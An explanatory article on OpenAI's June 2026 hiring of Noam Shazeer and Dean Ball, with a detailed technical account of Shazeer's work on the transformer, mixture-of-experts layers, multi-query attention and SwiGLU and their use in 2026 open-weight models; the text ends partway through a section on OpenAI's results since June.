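# OpenAI's hiring of Noam Shazeer and Dean Ball in June 2026

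## Who did OpenAI hire in June 2026, and for what?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, hired two prominent people in June 2026, and news of both hires came out within a day. Noam Shazeer left Google to lead OpenAI's research on architecture, which covers the computations a neural network performs and how they connect. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies nearly all current large language models. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, agreed to lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced a first step towards selling its shares to the public, and some commentators saw the two hires as parts of one plan.

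OpenAI is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its main rivals among frontier labs are Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving towards an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. To hold an IPO in the United States, a company must register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, on a form called an S-1. In a confidential filing, the company sends the regulator a draft of that registration. Officials then review the company's finances before prospective investors can see them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). Filing a draft does not oblige the company to go ahead with the IPO.

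OpenAI announced on Monday 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC, a week after Anthropic's own disclosure (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) is only a few sentences long. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote. It had not decided on timing, and "it may be a while", because some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* (2026) added that OpenAI had released no terms and had left open whether it would list at all. The filing date is uncertain. OpenAI wrote only that it had filed "recently", while CRN's *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* put the filing in May and Quartz (2026) put it in June. Reuters called OpenAI "IPO-bound" when it reported Shazeer's move, reflecting expectations in June,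 but the company had still not listed in early December.

### The announcements of 17 and 18 June

News of Shazeer's move came out first. The Information, a technology news site, reported at 5:09 p.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 17 June that OpenAI had told its staff about the move that day. Shazeer confirmed it on X the same evening, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X later that night to welcome him.

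Press accounts give different dates for the same evening's posts by Shazeer and Altman because of time zones. Just after 5 p.m. on 17 June in California was already 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many websites use for timestamps. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) therefore dates both posts 18 June, while the Reuters report, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026), places Shazeer's post on Wednesday the 17th.

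Axios reported Ball's hiring the next morning in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, an exclusive for which he had spoken to the outlet. The aggregator behind AI Brief's *Dean Ball joins OpenAI to lead Strategic Futures* (2026) timed the Axios story at 15:39 UTC on 18 June (8:39 a.m. in California), which was fifteen and a half hours after The Information's report. Ball also announced the job on X and in his newsletter, with a start date of 6 July. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he then worked, published its congratulations the same day.

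The common statement that OpenAI hired Ball "days" after Shazeer is wrong, at least as a description of the announcements. It appears in The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) and Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*. The announcements did not include the dates when the two men agreed to terms with OpenAI. The talks could have run at the same time for weeks, or one could have ended long before the other began.

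### Shazeer: lead for architecture research

Shazeer joined Google in 2000, when it had a few hundred employees, and worked early on the search engine's spell checker. He co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. In 2021 he and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, left to found the chatbot startup Character.AI after Google declined to push ahead with a chatbot they had championed. Google brought them both back in August 2024. By the time he resigned, Shazeer was a vice president of engineering and led Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, as The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*.

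Shazeer's own post named no role, as 9to5Google's *Gemini's co-lead is leaving Google to join OpenAI* noted. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in a separate post that Shazeer would be the company's new lead for architecture research. *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, reported Chen's wording. The Asia Business Daily's *Google Hired Him for $2.7 Billion* paraphrased Chen more loosely, as announcing research into methods for developing the next generation of models.

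According to 龙's Chinese summary of a report by The Information, *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为"Transformer之父"*, Shazeer was to explore new architectures and keep developing the transformer. Improvements to the transformer can go into the next model or the one after it, whereas a search for a successor may take years and may find nothing. 字母榜 presented the hire as the start of that search and left out the work on the existing design.

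Shazeer wrote that it was "a difficult decision to move on" and that he was proud of the team at Google and what they had built. Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's beginnings, that it "only took 10 years", and that he thought it would be "worth the wait". Google told reporters it was "grateful for Noam's meaningful contributions to Google over the years". None of these public statements gave a reason for his departure or its timing.

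Neither company announced what Shazeer would earn at OpenAI, in salary or in shares. The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* noted that they also hadn't given the terms of the move, a start date, or any precise account of his work beyond new architectures. In 2024, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology and for the return of Shazeer and part of his team. Some coverage confused that deal with his move to OpenAI. Republic World wrongly wrote that OpenAI had brought Shazeer "back" in a "multibillion-dollar deal", but he was not returning to OpenAI, and the deal was Google's. The headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) also runs the two events together, although the article makes clear that Google was the buyer.

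### Ball: head of Strategic Futures

Ball came from the policy world. He began as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, and became known for Hyperdimensional, his newsletter on AI and government. He then worked as a senior adviser on AI in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy before going to the Foundation for American Innovation. The press often called him the "architect" of the AI Action Plan. In *Biography*, on his website, Ball more narrowly calls himself its "primary staff drafter", while the foundation's executives wrote of his "co-authorship".

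Ball's title is Head of Strategic Futures. Graves and Bodach (2026) gave the same title in the foundation's notice, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, and added that he would stay on there as a non-resident senior fellow. Ball gave the fullest description of the job in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*. He described a small team that reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The team works on catastrophic risk, the effect of AI on jobs, recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems), and the relations between frontier labs, governments and society.

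The team works on public policy, such as proposals for legislation, and on internal governance, the rules and decision procedures by which a lab controls its own development and release of models. Ball gave the internal work as his main reason for joining, though much of the coverage passed over it and treated him as a hire for policy work in Washington. He had come to believe that labs would shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI. He wrote that his ideas about this would stay "hopelessly abstract" if he remained outside a lab.

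He told Axios, more simply, that he chose OpenAI because many of the key breakthroughs of recent years had happened there. Kwon said, "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing," and that he expected Ball to "pressure-test and shape our thinking". Ball had taken the job on the condition that he could keep writing in public without OpenAI's approval.

The announcements did not include Ball's pay or Shazeer's. Ball took up the job, as OpenAI's website shows. OpenAI published his essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) there on 18 November and gave his title as Head of Strategic Futures.

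### Were the hires a deliberate pair?

On 19 June The Next Web argued that OpenAI was "hiring for its stock-market debut on two very different fronts", the research lab and Washington, and that the two appointments "read as a deliberate pairing". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* similarly said the "dual appointments" showed a push for both a technological edge and influence over policy.

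The argument rests mostly on circumstantial evidence. OpenAI had just filed for an IPO after spending, by The Next Web's figure, $34 billion in the previous year. Within days of the filing, it faced an investigation by 42 state attorneys general. In the week before the hires, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models over export rules, which showed what the federal government could do to a frontier lab. A company in that position has good reason to want a famous researcher who appeals to investors and a former White House adviser who can deal with officials.

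That establishes a motive but not a plan, and The Next Web cited nobody at OpenAI who described a plan. The statements of 17 and 18 June do not connect the two men. Altman's remark about a ten-year wait suggests he wanted Shazeer long before any share offering, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI succeeded in hiring him in 2026. Ball wrote that he had been thinking of joining a lab for a few months when, "by stroke of luck", OpenAI asked whether he would like the role. His account shows that OpenAI approached him first and created the team deliberately. It is unknown whether the person at OpenAI who wanted someone like Ball was also thinking about Shazeer.

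The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because so many people were changing jobs that two well-known hires could easily fall in the same week by chance. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described other moves from the same part of June. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. The researcher Barret Zoph was leaving OpenAI again after rejoining earlier in the year. The chipmaker Nvidia took on the team behind the startup Essential AI, including the AI researcher Ashish Vaswani. OpenAI had also been recruiting outside research and policy. CRN listed among OpenAI's hires that year Denise Dresser, the former chief executive of the workplace-messaging company Slack, and Colleen Kapase, who had run Google Cloud's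 partner program.

The Next Web assumed that OpenAI recruited to improve its IPO. Axios pointed out that a forthcoming IPO is itself a recruiting advantage, because shares in a company that has yet to go public may have more room to rise than those of one already listed, such as Google's parent. The prospect of an IPO may therefore have helped OpenAI hire Shazeer, whether or not it wanted him for the sake of the IPO. Neither his terms nor his reasons are public, so the June record isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

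Pairing the two hires implies that OpenAI came out of that week stronger in research, in Washington and in the eyes of investors. That claim can be checked, and it could be true even if the timing was a coincidence. It could also be false even if OpenAI had planned the hires together for months, since Shazeer's reputation may not lead to better models and Ball's former colleagues may not listen to him.

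## What did Shazeer contribute to the design of language models?

Shazeer's reputation as a researcher rests largely on five papers he wrote at Google between 2017 and 2021, two of them alone and the others with two to seven co-authors. They cover the transformer, mixture-of-experts layers, a form of attention that makes generating text faster, and gated feed-forward layers. Google published all five, so other labs could use the ideas long before OpenAI hired him.

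A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts numbers inside the layers, which are called the model's parameters. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

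### Attention and the transformer

Until 2017 the leading translation programs were recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. Each step depends on the one before, so training could not make full use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks to help them relate words that are far apart. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network that used attention without recurrence.

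For each token, the model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens. The better the match, the more of the matching token's value goes into the result. For a whole text at once, the calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ gives one score for every pair of tokens. The model computes each score as a dot product, multiplying a query and a key entry by entry and adding up the results. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values. When a model generates text, a mask sets the scores of later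 tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. In the 2017 model d was 64, so a typical score would be about 8 in size. Two keys with scores of 8 and 0 would get softmax weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. At such extremes, a small change in the parameters hardly alters the output, so the gradients used in training are close to zero. After division by 8, the scores are 1 and 0, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. "Attention Is All You Need" presents this explanation as a suspicion and does not test it separately.

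A single attention calculation gives each token one weighted average, which blurs together the different reasons one word may matter to another. The 2017 model therefore ran eight calculations, or heads, side by side. Each had its own smaller queries, keys and values, with 64 entries instead of 512, so eight heads took about as much computation as one large one. In one published example, two heads in the fifth layer apparently linked the word "its" to the noun it referred to. On BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones, a version with one head scored 0.9 points lower than the best setting. A version with 32 heads also did slightly worse than the one with eight.

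Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so the model marks each token's position by adding a pattern of sine and cosine waves to its vector. This pattern needs no learned parameters. Learned position vectors worked about as well.

The larger of the two main models scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German translation test, more than two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. It beat a recurrent mixture-of-experts model from Shazeer's group at Google, which had scored 26.0 with a similar amount of computation. The smaller transformer also beat that model, scoring 27.3 with about a sixth of the computation.

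"Attention Is All You Need" lists eight authors as equal contributors, in random order. According to a note in the paper, Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method of representing word positions, and "became the other person involved in nearly every detail", alongside Ashish Vaswani. Dot-product attention already existed, and the paper added the scaling. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention, Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first transformer models, and the other four authors wrote much of the software and tested variants. Shazeer was therefore a co-inventor with an unusually large and well-documented share of the work, and descriptions of him as the transformer's inventor or "father" leave out Uszkoreit's founding idea.

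### Mixture of experts

Five months before the transformer paper, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) addressed the computation that larger models require in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. A network with more parameters can learn more from its training data, but an ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token, so the computation per token grows with the size of the model. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feed-forward network with many, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token.

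A small network called the gate, or router, chooses the experts. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a score for each expert and adds some random noise. It keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to minus infinity, and applies softmax, so that the chosen experts have weights adding up to 1 and all the others have a weight of exactly zero. The output of the layer is:

y = G(x)₁E₁(x) + G(x)₂E₂(x) + … + G(x)ₙEₙ(x)

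Here x is the token's vector, G(x)ᵢ is the gate's weight for expert i, and Eᵢ(x) is that expert's output. If an expert's weight is zero, the computer can skip that expert.

Suppose a layer has 64 experts with 100 million parameters each, and the gate picks two for each token. The layer stores 6.4 billion parameters, but each token uses 200 million of them, or about 3%. The share is higher for the whole model because every token also passes through the attention layers. The design reduces computation but not storage, since the next token might need a different pair of experts and all 64 have to be in memory.

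Two practical problems had held such designs back. One was that the gate tends to keep selecting the same few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early on learns faster, so the gate selects it even more often. Shazeer and his co-authors added two penalties to the training objective, one for unequal total gate weights across experts and one for unequal numbers of tokens. In a test with 256 experts, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load without the penalties and 1.14 times with both at a moderate setting. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

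The other problem was that chips work efficiently only on large batches. If the gate sends each of b tokens to k of n experts, each expert receives about kb/n tokens. In the example with 64 experts, a batch of 6,400 tokens gives each expert only about 200. The group kept one copy of each expert and pooled the tokens from many machines, so that each expert processed one large combined batch.

On a benchmark of about a billion words, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than models that used the same amount of computation per word. It also beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, with only 6% of the computation per word. On a corpus of 100 billion words, quality improved up to 65,536 experts, where perplexity was 39% below the comparable baseline. Quality got worse with 131,072 experts, the group's largest layer, which had the 137 billion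 parameters cited in the abstract.

Mixtures of experts date from the early 1990s, and other researchers had used them as layers in deep networks by 2013. The 2017 group advanced the idea by running only a handful of experts out of thousands and making that efficient on real hardware. Shazeer is the first of seven authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean. A footnote marks Azalia Mirhoseini and Krzysztof Maziarz as "equally major contributors". Unlike the transformer paper, this one has no note on who proposed what, so the gate and the penalties can only be credited to the group.

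These experts sat between recurrent layers. Shazeer and other Google researchers later moved them into the transformer, where they replaced the feed-forward networks. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) then simplified the routing. The 2017 paper had conjectured that a gate must use at least two experts per token, because it could learn only by comparing them. The new paper found that one was enough, and that using only one made the model faster without a loss of quality.

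Their Switch Transformer fixed in advance how many tokens each expert could take. The limit was the number of tokens in the batch divided by the number of experts, times a capacity factor. With 6,400 tokens, 64 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 125 tokens. Any beyond that skip the layer and pass unchanged to the next one, which typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens. A single balancing penalty replaced the earlier pair:

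penalty = α · N · (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the gate assigned to that expert, and α is a constant the researchers set to 0.01. The penalty is lowest when every expert gets an equal share.

A Switch model with 64 experts reached the quality of T5-Base, a standard Google model without experts, in one-seventh of the training time on the same hardware. The largest Switch model had 1.6 trillion parameters and, in training, reached a given level of perplexity four times as fast as the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. The gain in predicting text did not fully carry over to other tasks. A 395-billion-parameter version scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 89.3 for T5-XXL, though it had trained on only about half as much text. Training this version was also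 sometimes unstable, and the team did not solve that problem. William Fedus and Barret Zoph share first authorship of the paper, and Shazeer is the third author. Zoph was leaving OpenAI the month Shazeer joined.

### Multi-query attention and the key-value cache

Shazeer worked alone on the problem of making a trained transformer generate text quickly. During training, the whole text is already available, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel. When the model generates text, it has to produce tokens one at a time, and each new token requires the keys and values of every earlier one. To avoid recomputing them, the model stores them in a key-value cache, which it rereads at every step.

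Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, showed that this rereading sets the speed. A chip may calculate a hundred times faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. He found that the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic grows roughly as n/d + 1/b, where n is the length of the text, d is the width of the model's vectors, and b is the number of texts the chip handles at once. Handling more texts at once shrinks 1/b, but n/d grows as the text gets longer. Once the ratio nears 1, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

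A model of realistic size might have 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, keys and values of 128 numbers each, and two bytes per number. Each token then adds 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes to the cache, where the first 2 stands for a key plus a value. That is about 2.6 megabytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. A company serving many users at once needs a separate cache for each of their texts.

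In multi-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. This divides both the cache size and the n/d term by the number of heads. In the example, the cache shrinks from 262 gigabytes to about 4.

Shazeer tested the change on a translation model with eight heads and 211 million parameters. The decoder, the part that writes the translation, became twelve times faster, taking 3.8 microseconds per token instead of 46. Training took about as long as before. The translations scored 26.5 BLEU on the development data instead of 26.7, and 28.5 instead of 28.4 on the final test with the more thorough of two search methods. In a separate language model, perplexity rose from 29.9 to 30.2. Shrinking the cache by using fewer heads or smaller keys instead raised perplexity more, to between 30.9 and 31.2. The models were tiny by current standards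 and the speed test used texts of 128 tokens, so the twelvefold figure is weak evidence of the gain in a large model today. The arithmetic behind the speedup holds at any size, and it matters more as texts get longer.

Most later models adopted a compromise from other researchers at Google. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) divided the heads into groups and gave each group its own keys and values. They found that this grouped-query attention came close to the quality of ordinary multi-head attention at almost the speed of multi-query attention. They also showed how to convert an existing model to Shazeer's design with 5% of its original training computation. The choices compare as follows for the 80-layer example.

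| Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 64 (multi-head) | 2.6 MB | 262 GB |
| 8 (grouped-query) | 0.33 MB | 33 GB |
| 1 (multi-query) | 0.04 MB | 4 GB |

### Gated feed-forward layers

The other paper that Shazeer wrote alone concerns the feed-forward network. In the original transformer, this network multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, sets any negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first step with two parallel multiplications. One result passes through a smooth function and then scales the other, entry by entry, so that it works as an adjustable gate. The most widely used version is SwiGLU:

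SwiGLU layer(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

W, V and W₂ are learned matrices, ⊗ means multiplication entry by entry, and Swish(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the number of parameters the same for a fair comparison.

With equal computation, SwiGLU lowered the logarithm of perplexity from 1.677 to 1.636, a reduction of about 4% in perplexity. GEGLU, a similar variant, reached 1.633. Each of these results comes from a single run, but Shazeer also repeated shorter runs four times, and in those the improvement was more than five times the usual variation between runs. Scores on language-understanding tasks were noisier, though the gated versions scored higher on most of them.

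Yann Dauphin and colleagues had invented the gate earlier and used it in a different kind of network. Shazeer tried out variants in the transformer and measured them. He had no theory of why they worked and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons as poorly understood.

### What remains in use in 2026

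The best public evidence of how much Shazeer's designs are still used comes from technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These reports often give a model's full architecture, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish for their leading models.

The transformer and the mixture of experts have lasted best. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) cites the two 2017 papers for its model's basic design, which the developers chose partly to limit risk by using "proven architectural patterns". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a model that keeps both. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as the largest Switch Transformer, and 49 billion of them are active for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active.

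Three more reports give the number of experts. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released in 2025. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the first open-weight model from the startup Reflection.

| Model | All parameters | Active per token | Experts chosen per token | Source |
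|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion (11%) | 8 of 128 (6%) | *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* |
| Solar Open | 102.6 billion | 12 billion (12%) | 8 of 128 (6%), plus one that always runs | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| MiniMax-M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion (4%) | 8 of 256 (3%) | *The MiniMax-M2 Series* |
| Beam | 501.3 billion | 23.4 billion (5%) | 8 of 256 (3%) | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

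Eight of 256 experts is the same fraction as two of 64. None of these four models uses the single expert per token that the Switch Transformer made famous. Developers have moved towards using many small experts and choosing several for each token. Some also add a shared expert that processes every token, as in Solar Open and GLM-5, another large open model. *SPARE* (2026) lists GLM-5 as having 256 experts, with eight chosen per token and one shared.

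The methods for choosing experts have changed more. Beam's developers rely mainly on a technique that gives each expert a bias, a number added to its score only when the gate selects experts. Training raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of busy ones. The developers also use an older kind of balancing penalty, but it plays a minor role. By the end of Beam's main training run, the busiest expert had 1.04 times the load it would have had under perfect balance. Beam and Trinity Large also score experts with a sigmoid function, which rates each expert separately, instead of the softmax used in the 2017 gate. In DeepSeek-V4's first few layers, a fixed formula replaces the learned choice and assigns experts according to the token's identity.

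Shazeer's diagnosis that the cache limits speed has held up better than his exact remedy. Beam, MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-30B-A3B all use the grouped compromise of Ainslie and colleagues. The first two have 48 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 32 query heads and four sets. DeepSeek-V4 uses a single shared set, for which its paper cites Shazeer's 2019 paper. It also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens into one, uses each merged entry as both key and value, and in some layers attends to only the best-matching entries. At a million tokens, its cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with eight sets. The same reduction would shrink the cache in the 80-layer example from 328 gigabytes to less than 7. Shazeer noted in 2019 that sharing keys and values could be combined with compressing the cache or limiting attention to nearby tokens, and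 DeepSeek-V4 does all three.

Newer models have replaced or supplemented other parts of the 2017 attention design. MiniMax-M2 marks word order with rotary embeddings instead of Shazeer's sine and cosine pattern. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Beam uses them in some layers and no position signal in the rest. Beam and DeepSeek-V4 normalise queries and keys before comparing them, because very large scores can still destabilise training.

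Developers disagree about how much a model needs full attention, the transformer's central operation. In Beam, five of every six attention layers cover only the latest 512 tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model in which three of every four attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which compresses the past into a store of fixed size, so memory use in those layers does not grow with the text. The developers' published tests compare this method with another of the same type, not with full attention, so they cannot show that the mixed design performs as well as full attention in every layer. MiniMax tried a mixed design in an earlier model but returned to full attention in every layer of M2.

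SwiGLU is still the usual feed-forward design. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) reports that most high-performing language models use gated layers, most commonly SwiGLU. Beam's experts use it too. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) traces the adoption of SwiGLU through Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen, and tests a gate with a different shape. DeepSeek's engineers use SwiGLU but propose replacing it with a function that needs no exponentials or division, because those operations slow the chip down. At least one recent model already does without SwiGLU. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a system, built on an Nvidia model, whose experts have no gate and square the positive results of the first multiplication. The system also combines attention with Mamba layers, a modern form of recurrence, and still sends each token to six of 128 experts.

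## What did OpenAI gain when Shazeer left Google?

OpenAI gained a researcher with rare experience building very large models. Any lab could already use his best-known designs, so OpenAI did not gain those by hiring him. No known public credit links Shazeer to a model OpenAI has released since June, though a new architecture usually takes longer than that to reach a product. The $2.7 billion that Google paid in 2024 covered much more than Shazeer's services, though press accounts tended to measure the hire by that sum.

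### From Google to Character.AI

Shazeer joined Google in December 2000, left in 2009, came back in 2012 and returned again in 2024. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he first took the job to earn some money so he could do AI research later, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). He returned in 2012 after a lunch at Google with his wife, where he happened to sit near Jeff Dean and the early members of Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. The five papers that made his name all date from the nine years after that lunch.

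By 2020 he was also working on Meena, a chatbot project led by Daniel De Freitas. In an internal memo called "Meena Eats the World", Shazeer predicted that chatbots could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Google's executives declined to release Meena, citing concerns about safety and fairness, according to Huxiu, which drew partly on Wall Street Journal reporting. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Shazeer had been right about the demand for chatbots. The executives' safety concerns also had some substance, since families later sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

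Character.AI let people chat with assistants, fictional characters and imitations of celebrities. According to Huxiu's *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), it raised $150 million in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and people downloaded its mobile app more than 1.7 million times in the first week. Huxiu also reports that the high cost of inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, held the company back. Shazeer, who had analysed this problem in his 2019 paper on fast decoding, now had to cover the cost as chief executive.

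### How Google brought him back

Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that the $2.7 billion licensing deal of August 2024 required Shazeer to return to Google. Google licensed Character.AI's technology without buying the company, which could keep using the technology because the licence was non-exclusive. A takeover of that size would normally have required advance notice to US competition authorities, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not.

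About 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees, all from its research team, moved with the founders to work on Gemini, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, in the newsletter The Batch. The startup kept its chatbots but stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Its investors were to receive $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round.

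That round valued the company at $1 billion, so $88 a share implies a value of about $2.5 billion, close to the reported $2.7 billion. Google apparently paid about what a generous takeover would have cost, and most of the money probably went to the startup's shareholders. Shazeer's own shares brought him hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Huxiu cites.

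OpenAI hired Shazeer on terms that are not public. It may have paid far less than Google did in 2024, because it did not have to license a startup's technology or pay off investors. The 2024 price is still some evidence of his value, because Google's managers had worked with him for most of two decades and were willing to pay a great deal to get him back. He stayed only 22 months before resigning.

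### Gemini and the second departure

Shazeer became a technical lead for Gemini and led the pretraining of a new generation of its models, according to 龙's summary of a report by The Information. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of data. Developers have to settle most of the architecture before it starts. The Decoder wrote that Google had brought him back specifically to improve its reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

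Dey and Cai reported that Shazeer had received credit as a key figure in closing Gemini's gap with ChatGPT, but The Decoder judged that Google's reasoning models still had not caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both could be true, since a model can match its rivals in general use and still trail them on hard problems. Shazeer led Gemini with two others, and no published account separates his contribution from theirs.

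Shazeer has not publicly explained why he left. The fullest explanation comes from a commentator in Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), who blames Google's bureaucracy. On this account, conversational products still needed reviews by several departments after his return, which could take months, and Google's limits on what staff could say internally clashed with his temperament. OpenAI, by contrast, tests ideas quickly and puts them in front of users.

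This explanation fits Shazeer's 2021 departure better than his 2026 one. Google had refused to release Meena, but Gemini was already one of its main products when he left in 2026. Axios listed other factors that leading researchers weigh when choosing a lab, including money, computing power, the lab's chances of leading the field and trust in its leaders. Any of these might have decided Shazeer's move.

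### The work at OpenAI

Shazeer's role covers both new architectures and the existing transformer. When Mark Chen announced the role, he praised Shazeer's work on the transformer, mixture of experts and efficient decoding. The last two save computation, so OpenAI probably wants him to develop models that need less of it, as well as new kinds of model.

One reason to look for a new architecture is that transformers are bad at tracking changing situations. Huxiu describes a Google DeepMind paper on this weakness, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. A transformer can look back at everything in its context, but it has no running memory that it updates as events unfold. In one of the paper's examples, a model playing a number-guessing game gives contradictory hints. In another, a model first takes "bank" to mean the side of a river and later to mean a place that holds money.

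Recurrent networks had such a memory, and several proposed successors to the transformer are designed to restore one without losing the transformer's training speed. Today's reasoning models partly get around the problem by writing out intermediate steps and rereading them, but each step takes time and computation.

The paper's examples identify a weakness in transformers, but they do not establish Huxiu's conclusion that the next generation of models cannot simply be larger transformers. A different design would still have to do better at full scale and at a similar cost, and recent open-weight models have improved by modifying the transformer. OpenAI may gain more from Shazeer's work on the existing design than from the search for a replacement, although the search attracted more attention.

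### Results since June

OpenAI has released important models since it hired Shazeer in June, but he was probably hired too late to shape their architecture. It had announced the GPT-5.6 family by early July. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, from The Batch, lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, which it says is usual for OpenAI.

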